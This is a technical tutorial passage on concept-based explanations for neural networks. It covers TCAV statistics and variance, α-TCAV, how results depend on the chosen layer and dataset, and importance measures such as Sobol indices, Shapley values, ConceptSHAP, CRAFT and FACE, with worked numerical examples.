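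A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so zero and negative sensitivities both lead to a score of 0, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. In the two-unit layer from the first section, the predictor 3a₁ − 4a₂ doesn't respond to "striped" at all, yet it gets the same score as a network in which stripes lower every zebra logit.

The score is also uninformative when everything after the chosen layer is linear. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so either all the sensitivities are positive or none are. Every direction therefore scores 0 or 1, even one picked at random, so a perfect score in the last hidden layer of a classifier is weak evidence that a concept is important.

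In their original experiments, Kim and colleagues found mostly plausible scores. Two standard image classifiers were sensitive to red when classifying fire engines and to stripes when classifying zebras. They were also sensitive to "female" when classifying aprons, which points to a bias in the training data. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a relatively high score for grade 1. This is consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate.

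They also ran a controlled test with four networks, trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption during training. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, and the TCAV score was higher for the image than for the caption. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the score for the image were higher in networks trained with less reliable captions. The sign alone was enough to detect these differences, but whether a network relies on a picture or its caption is easier to detect than most differences between concepts.

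### Repeated runs and the t-test

Any two piles of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

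A value of t far from zero would be unlikely if the true average were 0.5. The threshold for significance was also halved to allow for two hypotheses, a Bonferroni correction. An analyst who screens hundreds of concepts needs more than a halved threshold, such as a test that controls the share of false discoveries.

Some CAVs for "dotted" had high scores for zebras in one middle layer, but they did not pass the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

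A small effect can pass the test if there are enough runs. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. With 10 runs, t is about 0.6, which is not significant. With 500 runs, t is about 4.5, which is strong evidence that the average isn't exactly 0.5, even though it is still only 0.52. The runs also share the same concept photographs. If all the striped examples happen to be fabrics, every run will have the same bias, which can make the scores consistent enough to pass the test.

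### How quickly a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how many random photographs are enough. They kept the concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, N, because labelled examples are scarce (about 50 per concept in a widely used collection) and random ones are easy to get. They measured variability by summing the variances of the CAV's entries across runs.

The simplest kind of CAV is the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the random examples. Only the random average changes between runs, and the variance of an average of N independent examples is the variance of a single example divided by N. Using ten times as many random examples therefore reduces the variance of the CAV to a tenth.

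For logistic regression, they prove that the CAV of a large sample is approximately normally distributed around a limiting vector, again with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Random activations surround the average concept activation, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term adjusts at a steady rate as random examples come to outnumber concept examples.
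- The CAV approaches one fixed vector as N grows.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough.

The third assumption already implies that the CAV converges, so the theorem adds only how fast it converges and how the remaining errors are distributed. For a given photograph, sensitivity is a fixed weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on four types of data: photographs, census records, film reviews, and combinations of images and text. The models ranged from a small network that predicts income to the language model SmolLM2 and the image-and-text models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. For each N between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They summarised many of the results by fitting a curve a/N + b, where b should be zero if the variance follows 1/N exactly. These are the fits for one layer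 of the image classifier ResNet-50, with the values they imply at both ends of the range:

| How the CAV is computed | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

In this layer, the 1/N decline in variance holds well only for the difference of averages, although Wenkmann and Garreau call it universal. For the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, using thirty times as many random photographs lowers the variance by only 37%. One possible reason is that the training algorithm is itself random, and adding photographs would not change that.

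The 1/N rule also leaves out the variance from sampling the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept examples and the random photographs as random samples. For a difference of averages, the variance is then the sum of one term per group, and each term shrinks only as its own group grows. If single activations in both groups have a variance of 1 along the gradient, then with 50 examples in each group the variance of the sensitivity is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 5,000 random photographs with the same 50 concept examples only reduces it to 0.0202. Wenkmann and Garreau found experimentally that CAVs became more stable when they added concept examples.

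### Why the TCAV score may not settle

The TCAV score may keep varying between runs even as the CAV becomes more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, more data brings the measured sensitivity closer to zero, but it is still positive in about half of all runs, whether N is 10 or 10 million.

Adding more zebra photographs doesn't necessarily help, because they all share one CAV and the borderline ones may change sign together. Suppose 60% of the photographs have clearly positive sensitivities, 10% have clearly negative ones, and the other 30% are borderline and change sign together. The score then jumps between 0.6 and 0.9.

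How much this matters depends on the model and the method. In one layer of a language model that classifies film reviews, the fitted curve for logistic regression puts the standard deviation of the TCAV score at 0.24 for N = 10 and still at 0.15 for N = 300. For the concept "female" in the income model, with a support vector machine, the standard deviation is still 0.27 at N = 300, so a score of 0.7 can fall below 0.5 in an ordinary run.

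Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the score stayed approximately constant in most settings, but their fitted curves are more mixed. For another layer of ResNet-50, the variance falls tenfold between N = 10 and N = 300 (the standard deviation drops from 0.09 to 0.03). For the language model just mentioned, the constant b is almost zero when the CAV is a difference of averages.

Some of the plateaus may also be slow declines. A sensitivity of exactly zero should be rare in a network with many units unless the gradient itself is zero, in which case the sign cannot change between runs. A tiny sensitivity is more likely. If it is one hundredth of the noise from a single example, N must reach 40,000 before the sensitivity is two standard errors from zero. In an experiment that stops at N = 300, such an input looks the same as one with zero sensitivity.

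For a stable CAV, needed for example to steer a model by adding the vector to its activations, they advise using the difference of averages with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they advise dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, a procedure Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. If the runs are independent, the average of s scores has 1/s the variance of a single run's score. When Wenkmann and Garreau split a total of 2,000 random photographs into more runs, the variance of the average declined.

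### From votes to probabilities

Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite for TCAV scores: train one CAV on all the examples and change how the score treats sensitivities near zero. Their argument starts from a model of the sensitivity for one fixed input:

S is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N

Here μ is the sensitivity that an unlimited number of examples would give, σ is the noise from a single example, and N is now the total number of examples used for the CAV. The model is reasonable for large N because averages of many independent examples are approximately normal.

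Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(2) is about 0.98, and Φ(−2) is about 0.02. Under the model, the measured sensitivity is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ).

A Multi-TCAV score depends on the number of examples per run as well as on the network, and smaller runs move it towards 0.5. Suppose μ is 0.1, σ is 1 and there are 400 examples. A single CAV trained on all of them gives the correct positive sign with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the analyst splits them into 20 runs of 20, each run is correct with probability Φ(0.45), or 67%. The average score for this input will then be near 0.67, and more runs of 20 examples will only make the estimate of 0.67 more precise.

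The alternative, α-TCAV, replaces each vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is zero. The parameter α determines how steep the curve is. With α close to zero, every input contributes about 0.5, and with a very large α the ordinary TCAV score returns. For one input, each type of score has a well-known distribution across repetitions of the whole procedure:

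| Score | Possible values | Distribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0 or 1 | Bernoulli (a single weighted coin flip) | Φ(√N μ/σ) |
| Multi-TCAV, with s runs of n examples | 0, 1/s, 2/s, …, 1 | Binomial, divided by s | Φ(√n μ/σ) |
| α-TCAV | Anything between 0 and 1 | Probit-normal (Φ of a normal variable) | Φ(αμ / √(1 + α²σ²/N)) |

For one choice of α, the score is a probability. Suppose that before measuring anything, an analyst considers all values of μ equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. Bayes' rule then says that after a measurement of S, μ is normally distributed around S with variance σ²/N. The probability that μ is positive is therefore

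P(μ > 0, given S) = Φ(√N S/σ)

This is the α-TCAV score with α = √N/σ. For example, if S = 0.02, σ = 1 and N = 400, the standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05. S is then 0.4 standard errors above zero, and the score is Φ(0.4), about 0.66. Ordinary TCAV would count this as 1. If another sample gave S = −0.02, the ordinary TCAV value would drop to 0, while the α-TCAV score would drop only to 0.34.

Schnoor and colleagues also derive a flatter setting, α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, which gives the same average as Multi-TCAV with s runs, with a variance that is never larger. For a concept with no effect, the variance is about a third smaller. With s = 5, the score in the example becomes Φ(0.2), or 0.58.

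The calibrated setting reduces the instability for neutral concepts but does not remove it. When μ is zero, the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large N is. One repetition in ten will therefore give a score below 0.05 or above 0.95 for a concept that has no effect. The score's variance stays at 1/12, compared with 1/4 for ordinary TCAV. The score equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test of whether μ is positive.

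The flat prior also matters because it treats huge effects as no less plausible than tiny ones, although most concepts an analyst might try probably have little effect on a given class. Suppose true sensitivities are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the standard error in the example. For a measured S of 0.1, the flat prior gives a 98% probability that μ is positive, but the correct figure is 92%. The risk of a wrong sign is then more than three times the risk implied by the score.

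Schnoor and colleagues score a whole class by averaging the probabilities for its photographs. They estimate the noise separately for each photograph because it depends on the gradient. The class score is the expected fraction of photographs with a positive true sensitivity. A score of 0.66 could mean that the sign is uncertain for every photograph, or that it is clearly positive for two thirds of them and clearly negative for the rest. An analyst would have to look at the individual probabilities to tell which.

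Each of these probabilities concerns the sign of an effect, given that the CAV comes from a limited sample, and doesn't measure the effect's size. A sensitivity of 0.001 measured with 10 million examples would get a probability of 99.9%, while a sensitivity of 0.02 measured with 400 examples gets 66%. The probability also isn't the chance that a photograph contains stripes, since even the plain brown horse could score close to 1.

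### Soft votes on birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on three networks, using ten attributes and ten species from a data set of labelled bird photographs. For totals of 40, 160 and 400 examples, they drew 250 new samples and computed every score from each sample, with five runs for Multi-TCAV.

The true sensitivities are unknown, so a more precise reference concept activation vector (CAV) was computed from separate data, and the scores were tested on how well they predicted the sign of the sensitivity under that CAV. The error was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25.

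The first of two reference directions was the average of all photographs with an attribute minus the average of all those without it. Some species have an attribute much more often than others, so this direction may partly encode the species. The second reference direction came from comparing photographs with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging over species.

Ordinary TCAV varied most between samples, and the setting that matches Multi-TCAV varied least. The calibrated setting had the best overall Brier score against the pooled reference, but the flatter setting was generally more robust when the reference was species-balanced. Some of the smooth scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced class scores as the number of examples grew, because more data gave a more precise estimate of the pooled direction, and the species-balanced reference measured a different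 direction.

The Brier scores cover only inputs whose reference sensitivity was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero. This is sensible, since the sign of the others is unknown, but it excludes the borderline cases that smoothing was designed to handle. Smoothing also hardly changed the order of the concepts, with rank correlations close to 1 between ordinary TCAV and the calibrated version. An analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would therefore gain little from smoothing.

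### Changing the layer

None of the standard errors above account for the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues examined whether CAVs from two layers can be consistent, meaning that adding the first to the earlier layer's activation always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's activation. This would be possible if the layers in between were linear. But if a layer replaces negative values with zero, adding 0.5 to a unit raises the output by 0.5 when the unit starts at 1 and by nothing when it starts at −1. No single vector added to the later layer's activation can match both effects.

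In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects TCAV scores. The table shows the average score for the class "zebra" across the layers of three image classifiers, with the standard deviation between layers in parentheses.

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.601 (0.145) |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.618 (0.095) |
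| Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.484 (0.130) |

In GoogLeNet, "dotted" averages slightly below the neutral value, but its score varies so much between layers that an analyst could choose one in which dots appear to matter for zebras. In one layer, all three concepts score high. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" has a higher average than "striped", perhaps because the network represents the two patterns similarly.

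He and colleagues propose combining the CAVs from all layers into a single representation, then translating it back into a vector for each layer. This reduced the standard deviation of TCAV scores between layers for "dotted" in GoogLeNet from 0.218 to 0.019. However, they train the combination partly to minimise the variance of these scores, so a large reduction is expected and does not show that the new scores are more accurate.

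Forcing a concept's score to agree across layers could hide useful differences between them. Kim and colleagues found that textures such as stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, whereas the link between ping-pong balls and a particular race grew stronger closer to the output. They considered layers near the output to have a more direct influence on the prediction.

### Changing the photographs

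The photographs that define a concept matter at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for the same 32 concepts in the same scene classifier from two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well. Given a random photograph with the concept and one without, they ranked the one with the concept higher 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, averaged only about 0.08 and was slightly negative for "rock".

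They suspect the collections differ in what they contain, and that this is responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

Two vectors can detect the same concept even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations vary independently across photographs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. But the activations along them have a correlation of +0.98 across photographs, because almost all the variation comes from the first unit. If the first unit encodes a concept, both vectors would detect it about equally well.

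Two CAVs can detect a concept equally well but give opposite signs for its effect on the logit. If the gradient is (1, 0.5), the vector (1, 10) gives a sensitivity of 1 + 5 = 6 and the vector (1, −10) gives 1 − 5 = −4, before scaling to length one. This is another reason why the accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV is a poor guide to the TCAV score.

A concept's position in the picture can matter too. Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial data set, Elements, in which they could control the colour, texture and position of every shape. If the examples had stripes only on the left, the CAV could represent "stripes on the left". This is a problem if the analyst doesn't notice it. But an analyst can also compare a vector for stripes on the left with one for stripes on the right to test whether the network treats them the same way.

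They also re-examined an earlier use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. The concept vectors were so entangled that the explanations could not be interpreted, and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a CAV meant. For example, a vector that separates a skin feature from random skin photographs may differ from one that separates it from photographs chosen to be otherwise similar.

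Someone who supplies the concept examples can exploit this dependence. He et al. used an existing attack to alter the "dotted" photographs so that their activations in one layer moved closer to those of "striped" photographs. This raised the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras in that layer from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed. With the combined vector, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

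Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend taking concept examples from a data set similar to the network's training data. Nicolson and colleagues advise computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected relationships, and visualising whether a vector depends on position. None of this requires retraining the network. If the sign of an effect changes with the layer or the collection of photographs, a narrow error bar from repeated random samples does not show that the effect is reliable.

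## How much of the output is due to each concept?

To find out how much of a zebra logit comes from stripes, an analyst must compare it with the logit the network would produce without them. Ablation does this directly by removing one concept and keeping the rest. Total Sobol indices and Shapley values average over many combinations of present and absent concepts. These scores can disagree even when the output depends on only two concepts, because sometimes both are necessary and sometimes either is enough.

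### Taking one concept away

Suppose a factorization has rewritten an activation as u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, where uᵢ is the amount of concept i. Writing the output as a function g of these amounts, the ablation effect of concept i is

Δᵢ = g(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, uₖ) − g(u₁, …, 0, …, uₖ)

Measuring the effect of removing each concept takes one run of the rest of the network with all concepts present and one more for each concept. In the two-unit layer from the first section, with the logit 2a₁ + a₂, removing "striped" lowers the logit from 12 to 0.56, so its effect is 11.44. When g is linear, as it is here, the effect always equals sensitivity times activation.

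Unlike sensitivity, ablation detects a concept even when its effect has levelled off, as when a photograph already has more than enough stripes.

The result depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the concept's amount. Suppose the average activation along "striped" is 4. Replacing 5.2 with 4 instead of 0 lowers the logit by only 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64. A baseline of 0 represents a photograph with no stripes, and a baseline of 4 represents a typical photograph.

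Removing a concept is also ambiguous when concept vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose the vectors for "striped" and "grass" have a dot product of 0.6, and a photograph contains one unit of each. Its activation along "striped" is then 1.6. Setting the coefficient of "striped" to zero leaves an activation of 0.6 along that direction, which comes from the grass. Subtracting the full 1.6 along that direction also removes part of the grass.

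### Shares of variance

Total Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, applied them to concepts by multiplying each coefficient by a random number Mᵢ, called a mask. The masks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the baseline is again zero. With Y for the output under these masks, the total index is

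Sᵢ = E[Var(Y, given all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when only Mᵢ changes and all the other masks are fixed, averaged over the possible settings of the others.

One can also split the output into a constant, a term for each concept, a term for each pair, and so on. Because the masks are independent, these terms can be chosen to be uncorrelated, and their variances add up to Var(Y). A concept's total index is the share of Var(Y) that comes from all terms containing it. An interaction between two concepts counts fully towards both, so total indices can add up to more than 1.

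Unlike a ranking by activation variance, Sobol indices can detect a concept that every zebra photograph contains in the same amount, because the variation comes from the masks. But the indices don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. If a logit is the sum of three concepts' contributions, 3, −2 and 1, the indices are proportional to the squares of those contributions (64%, 29% and 7%), so the concept that lowers the logit ranks second.

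Fel and colleagues estimate each index with the Jansen estimator. It draws two sets of masks and replaces only concept i's mask in the first set with the one from the second. It squares the resulting change in output, averages this over the draws, and divides by twice the total variance. The draws follow a sequence that covers the range of masks more evenly than random numbers. With 25 concepts and 32 draws, this requires at least 32 × 26 = 832 runs of the later layers.

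CRAFT collects the photographs that a network assigns to a class, correctly or not. It then factorizes the activations of random crops from these photographs into non-negative concepts. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

The researchers compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores by removing concepts in order of importance and recording how quickly the logit fell. They repeated this with five random seeds on 100,000 images each. The logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking, including when other methods, such as principal component analysis, supplied the concepts. The test favored the Sobol indices, since a ranking does well by putting concepts with large effects first and the TCAV score ignores the size of an effect.

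In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to text. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to tell positive from negative film reviews, and added a step that replaces negative values with zero so that non-negative factorization would work. The most important concepts for negative reviews included ones they named "the worst movie" and "boring/stupid movie". Removing concepts in Sobol order lowered the logit faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. The ranking is therefore informative, but they did not test whether simple ablation would have done as well.

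Ablation can also connect concepts with words. Removing one word from a sentence and recomputing the concept's coefficient shows how much that word contributes to the concept. It doesn't show how much the word contributes to the classification, which also depends on the layers after the concept.

### AND and OR by hand

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among contributors. Let value(S) be the output when only the concepts in a set S are present. With m concepts, the Shapley value of concept i is

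φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [value(S with i) − value(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in S come before i. The formula therefore gives concept i's average marginal contribution when concepts are added one at a time in a random order.

Suppose two concepts are each present with probability 1/2, independently of each other. An AND function outputs 1 only if both are present, and an OR function outputs 1 if at least one is.

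For AND, the output is 1 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the second concept is absent, the output is always 0 and the first concept causes no variance. If the second is present, the output equals the first concept, with a variance of 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, so the first concept's total Sobol index is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3. For OR, the variance is again 3/16, and the first concept matters only when the second is absent, so its index is also 2/3. By symmetry, the second concept has the same index under each rule.

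To compute the Shapley values, we can add the two concepts in only two orders. The concept added last raises the output from 0 to 1 under AND, and the concept added first does so under OR. Each concept is first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 under both rules.

Ablation distinguishes AND from OR. When both concepts are present, removing one changes the output by 1 under AND and by 0 under OR. The two concepts' effects add up to 2 under AND, although the output is only 1. Under OR they add up to 0, which could mislead an analyst into thinking neither concept matters.

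The pairwise Shapley interaction measures the difference explicitly:

value(both) − value(first only) − value(second only) + value(neither)

| Score | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index of each concept | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value of each concept | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing one when both are present | 1 | 0 |
| Pairwise Shapley interaction | +1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means that two concepts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative interaction means that they are at least partly interchangeable. With 25 concepts there are 300 pairs, so a full list of interactions is much harder to read than a ranking of the concepts.

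The same function can have different Sobol indices under different masks. The indices in the table assume masks that are either on or off, but CRAFT's masks take all values between 0 and 1. With CRAFT's masks, if a network computes AND as the product of the two amounts, the index is 4/7 instead of 2/3, and the interaction's share of the variance falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

### Shapley values over completeness

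In 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used Shapley values to divide up completeness instead of a single logit. They begin with the concept scores of an input, the dot products of its activations with the concept vectors, and set values below a threshold to zero. A small auxiliary network translates these scores back into an activation, and the unchanged later layers of the original network turn that activation into a prediction. Completeness is then

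(accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original network − chance accuracy)

Random guessing among 50 equally common classes is right 2% of the time. If a network is right 90% of the time, and at most 75% accuracy can be reached using the concept scores alone, completeness is (0.75 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.83.

Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, not the network's predictions. Two classifiers can each be right 90% of the time and still agree on only 80% of the photographs, if they make their mistakes on different ones. A completeness of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's predictions.

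ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value with completeness as value(S). Removing a concept means withholding its score from the auxiliary network. By definition, this network should be the best possible one for each set of concepts, so there is no need to choose a number, such as zero, to represent a missing concept. But 53 concepts have about 9 quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values with KernelSHAP, a regression method.

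ConceptSHAP is the only way to assign importance that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the concepts' scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every set of other concepts get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two completeness measures together, each concept's score for the sum is the sum of its two scores.

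Additivity also lets an analyst compute a score for each class, because the class scores, weighted by class size, add up to the overall score. The axioms justify how completeness is divided among the concepts, but not the choice of completeness as the total to divide.

The exclusive or (XOR) function shows why sets of concepts matter. Suppose a network's output is 1 if an odd number of m independent concepts are present. Completeness is 1 with all m concepts but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the rest are then useless for predicting the output. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a score of 1/m, whereas none would seem to matter if each were judged by its separate accuracy.

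In a test on film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The first concept covered direct criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and the second covered milder negative remarks. Yeh and colleagues appended five text fragments typical of a concept to every test review and measured the average prediction, where a low number means a negative review.

| Added text | Average prediction | ConceptSHAP |
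|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | – |
| Random sentences | 0.498 | – |
| Concept 1: direct criticism | 0.103 | 0.280 |
| Concept 2: milder negative remarks | 0.364 | 0.306 |
| Concept 3: remarks about the plot | 0.594 | 0.174 |
| Concept 4: strong praise | 0.678 | 0.141 |

The direct criticism changed the prediction most, but the milder remarks had the higher ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the concept for milder remarks helps to identify weakly negative reviews that the concept for direct criticism misses. If so, a concept's contribution to accuracy across a data set doesn't reliably indicate how strongly it affects an individual prediction. The four scores add up to 0.90, not the 0.97 that efficiency requires, perhaps because of errors in the regression estimate.

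Yeh and colleagues connect completeness to singular values by proving that, under strict conditions, the first m principal components maximize a surrogate of completeness that uses squared error in place of accuracy. The proof requires that the later layers preserve all distances between activations, that the network give the correct class a probability of exactly 1 for every input, that the translation back into activations be linear, and that the input count as a single part. Principal components minimize the squared error in the activations, and if distances stay the same, they minimize it in the outputs too.

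Later layers that preserve distances amplify every direction equally, which is also when ranking by singular value is correct for a linear readout. Yeh and colleagues call the conditions extremely stringent. Their own method, which trains the concept vectors for completeness, reached higher completeness than principal components on photographs of 50 kinds of animals.

### Ordinary attribution, applied to concepts

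Attribution methods score the pixels of an image by their effect on the output. In 2023, Fel and colleagues showed that concept importance methods are the same methods applied to concept coefficients instead of pixels, and they adapted seven attribution methods to concepts. Taking the gradient with respect to a coefficient gives the sensitivity behind TCAV. Setting a coefficient to zero is called occlusion.

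The table compares some of these methods when the concepts come from the last hidden layer, where the logit is linear. wᵢ is the logit's sensitivity to concept i, and uᵢwᵢ is the concept's contribution to the logit. The last row follows from the Sobol formula above.

| Method | How it scores concept i | Result in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity to uᵢ | wᵢ |
| Gradient times input | Sensitivity times uᵢ | uᵢwᵢ |
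| Integrated gradients | uᵢ times the average sensitivity as all coefficients grow from zero to their actual values | uᵢwᵢ |
| Occlusion | Change when uᵢ becomes zero | uᵢwᵢ |
| RISE | Average output under random masks that leave uᵢ intact | uᵢwᵢ/2 plus a constant |
| Total Sobol index | Share of variance under random masks | (uᵢwᵢ)² divided by the sum of these squares |

The paper's derivation for integrated gradients has an extra factor of 1/2. This would leave half of the concepts' total contribution unexplained, but it doesn't change their ranking.

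Fel and colleagues compared eight methods of scoring concept importance in ResNet50 using three tests: removing concepts in order of importance, adding them in order of importance, and removing random sets to see whether the change in output correlates with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. On average, the methods did better in later layers on all three tests. Fel and colleagues also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal on these tests for the last hidden layer. The plain gradient lacks this guarantee because it ignores how much of a concept is present.

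The proof is less impressive than it sounds because all three tests remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. In a linear layer, the effect of this is exactly uᵢwᵢ, so the methods that rank concepts by uᵢwᵢ are optimal. The theorem doesn't show that zero is a sensible baseline, and it doesn't apply to earlier layers.

In those layers, methods that agree in the last layer can give different scores. Suppose a network computes AND as the larger of 0 and u₁ + u₂ − 1, and OR as the smaller of 1 and u₁ + u₂. When u₁ and u₂ are both 1, gradient times input and ablation both give each concept 1 for AND and 0 for OR. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each concept 1/2 for both AND and OR.

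### When the reconstruction changes the prediction

All these scores describe the output computed from the concepts, which may differ from the original output because the factorization is approximate. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by taking photographs that a network had classified correctly and replacing each activation with its reconstruction. With CRAFT's concepts, the network still classified only 40% of the train photographs correctly. A Sobol index for "train" would therefore partly describe outputs that no longer identify a train.

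FACE keeps CRAFT's non-negative factorization and Sobol indices but changes how it chooses the concepts. It minimizes

½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ p′)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. In the second term, p and p′ are the class probabilities computed from the original and reconstructed activations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and p′ are equal and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

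The table shows averages over ten ImageNet classes. The insertion score is the average accuracy while concepts are added in order of importance, and the deletion score is the average loss of accuracy while they are removed. Higher is better for both.

| Network and method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
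| ResNet-34, FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV2, CRAFT | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| MobileNetV2, FACE | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

In ResNet-34, FACE preserves the predictions slightly better but rebuilds the activations slightly worse, so a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more faithful predictions. Bhusal and colleagues also cite an inequality that limits how far the probabilities can shift for a given divergence, but the limit is loose. At a divergence of 0.22, up to about a third of the probability could still move to other classes.

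The higher deletion scores are harder to interpret. If a factorization put everything that predicts "train" into a single concept, removing that concept first would immediately destroy the accuracy and earn a nearly perfect score. But the explanation would be useless, because it would only repeat the prediction. FACE's importance scores were in fact more concentrated on a few concepts than CRAFT's. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand the new concepts better.

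The choice of factorization can also change which concept ranks as most important. For photographs of rabbits in the same network, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Results also depend on where the optimization starts. For the class "golf", FACE's deletion score was 0.92 when it started from a modified singular value decomposition and 0.39 when it started from random matrices. That difference is larger than the average difference between FACE and CRAFT. Both methods rely on non-negative factorization, which generally has no unique solution, so a precise Sobol estimate for one solution doesn't account for this uncertainty.

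Another approach keeps what the concepts miss as a separate remainder. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) does this with an existing method that represents each concept by several directions and adds a further set of directions for everything else. In the last hidden layer, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the logit. This shows how much of the logit the concepts miss, but the division among the concepts still isn't unique.

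### Concepts that occur together

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the output, they depend on which concepts are in the list. For the photograph with one unit each of "striped" and "grass", suppose the logit has a sensitivity of 1 to both. If both concepts are in the list, each contributes 1 to the logit of 2. If the list contains only "striped", projecting the activation onto it attributes 1.6 to stripes and leaves a remainder of 0.4. The total is 2 in both cases, but leaving "grass" off the list raises the contribution of stripes by 60%.

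Shapley values split credit between duplicate concepts, which can change the ranking. Suppose "striped" accounts for 0.6 of the completeness and "grass" for 0.4. If a second vector carries the same information as "striped", the two get 0.3 each and "grass" ranks first. Ablation would give both copies zero because either can replace the other. To limit duplicates, Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concept vectors with a dot product above 0.95, which reduced 70 concepts to 53 in the animal photographs. This filter can still miss duplicates, because two vectors can point in very different directions and have almost perfectly correlated activations.

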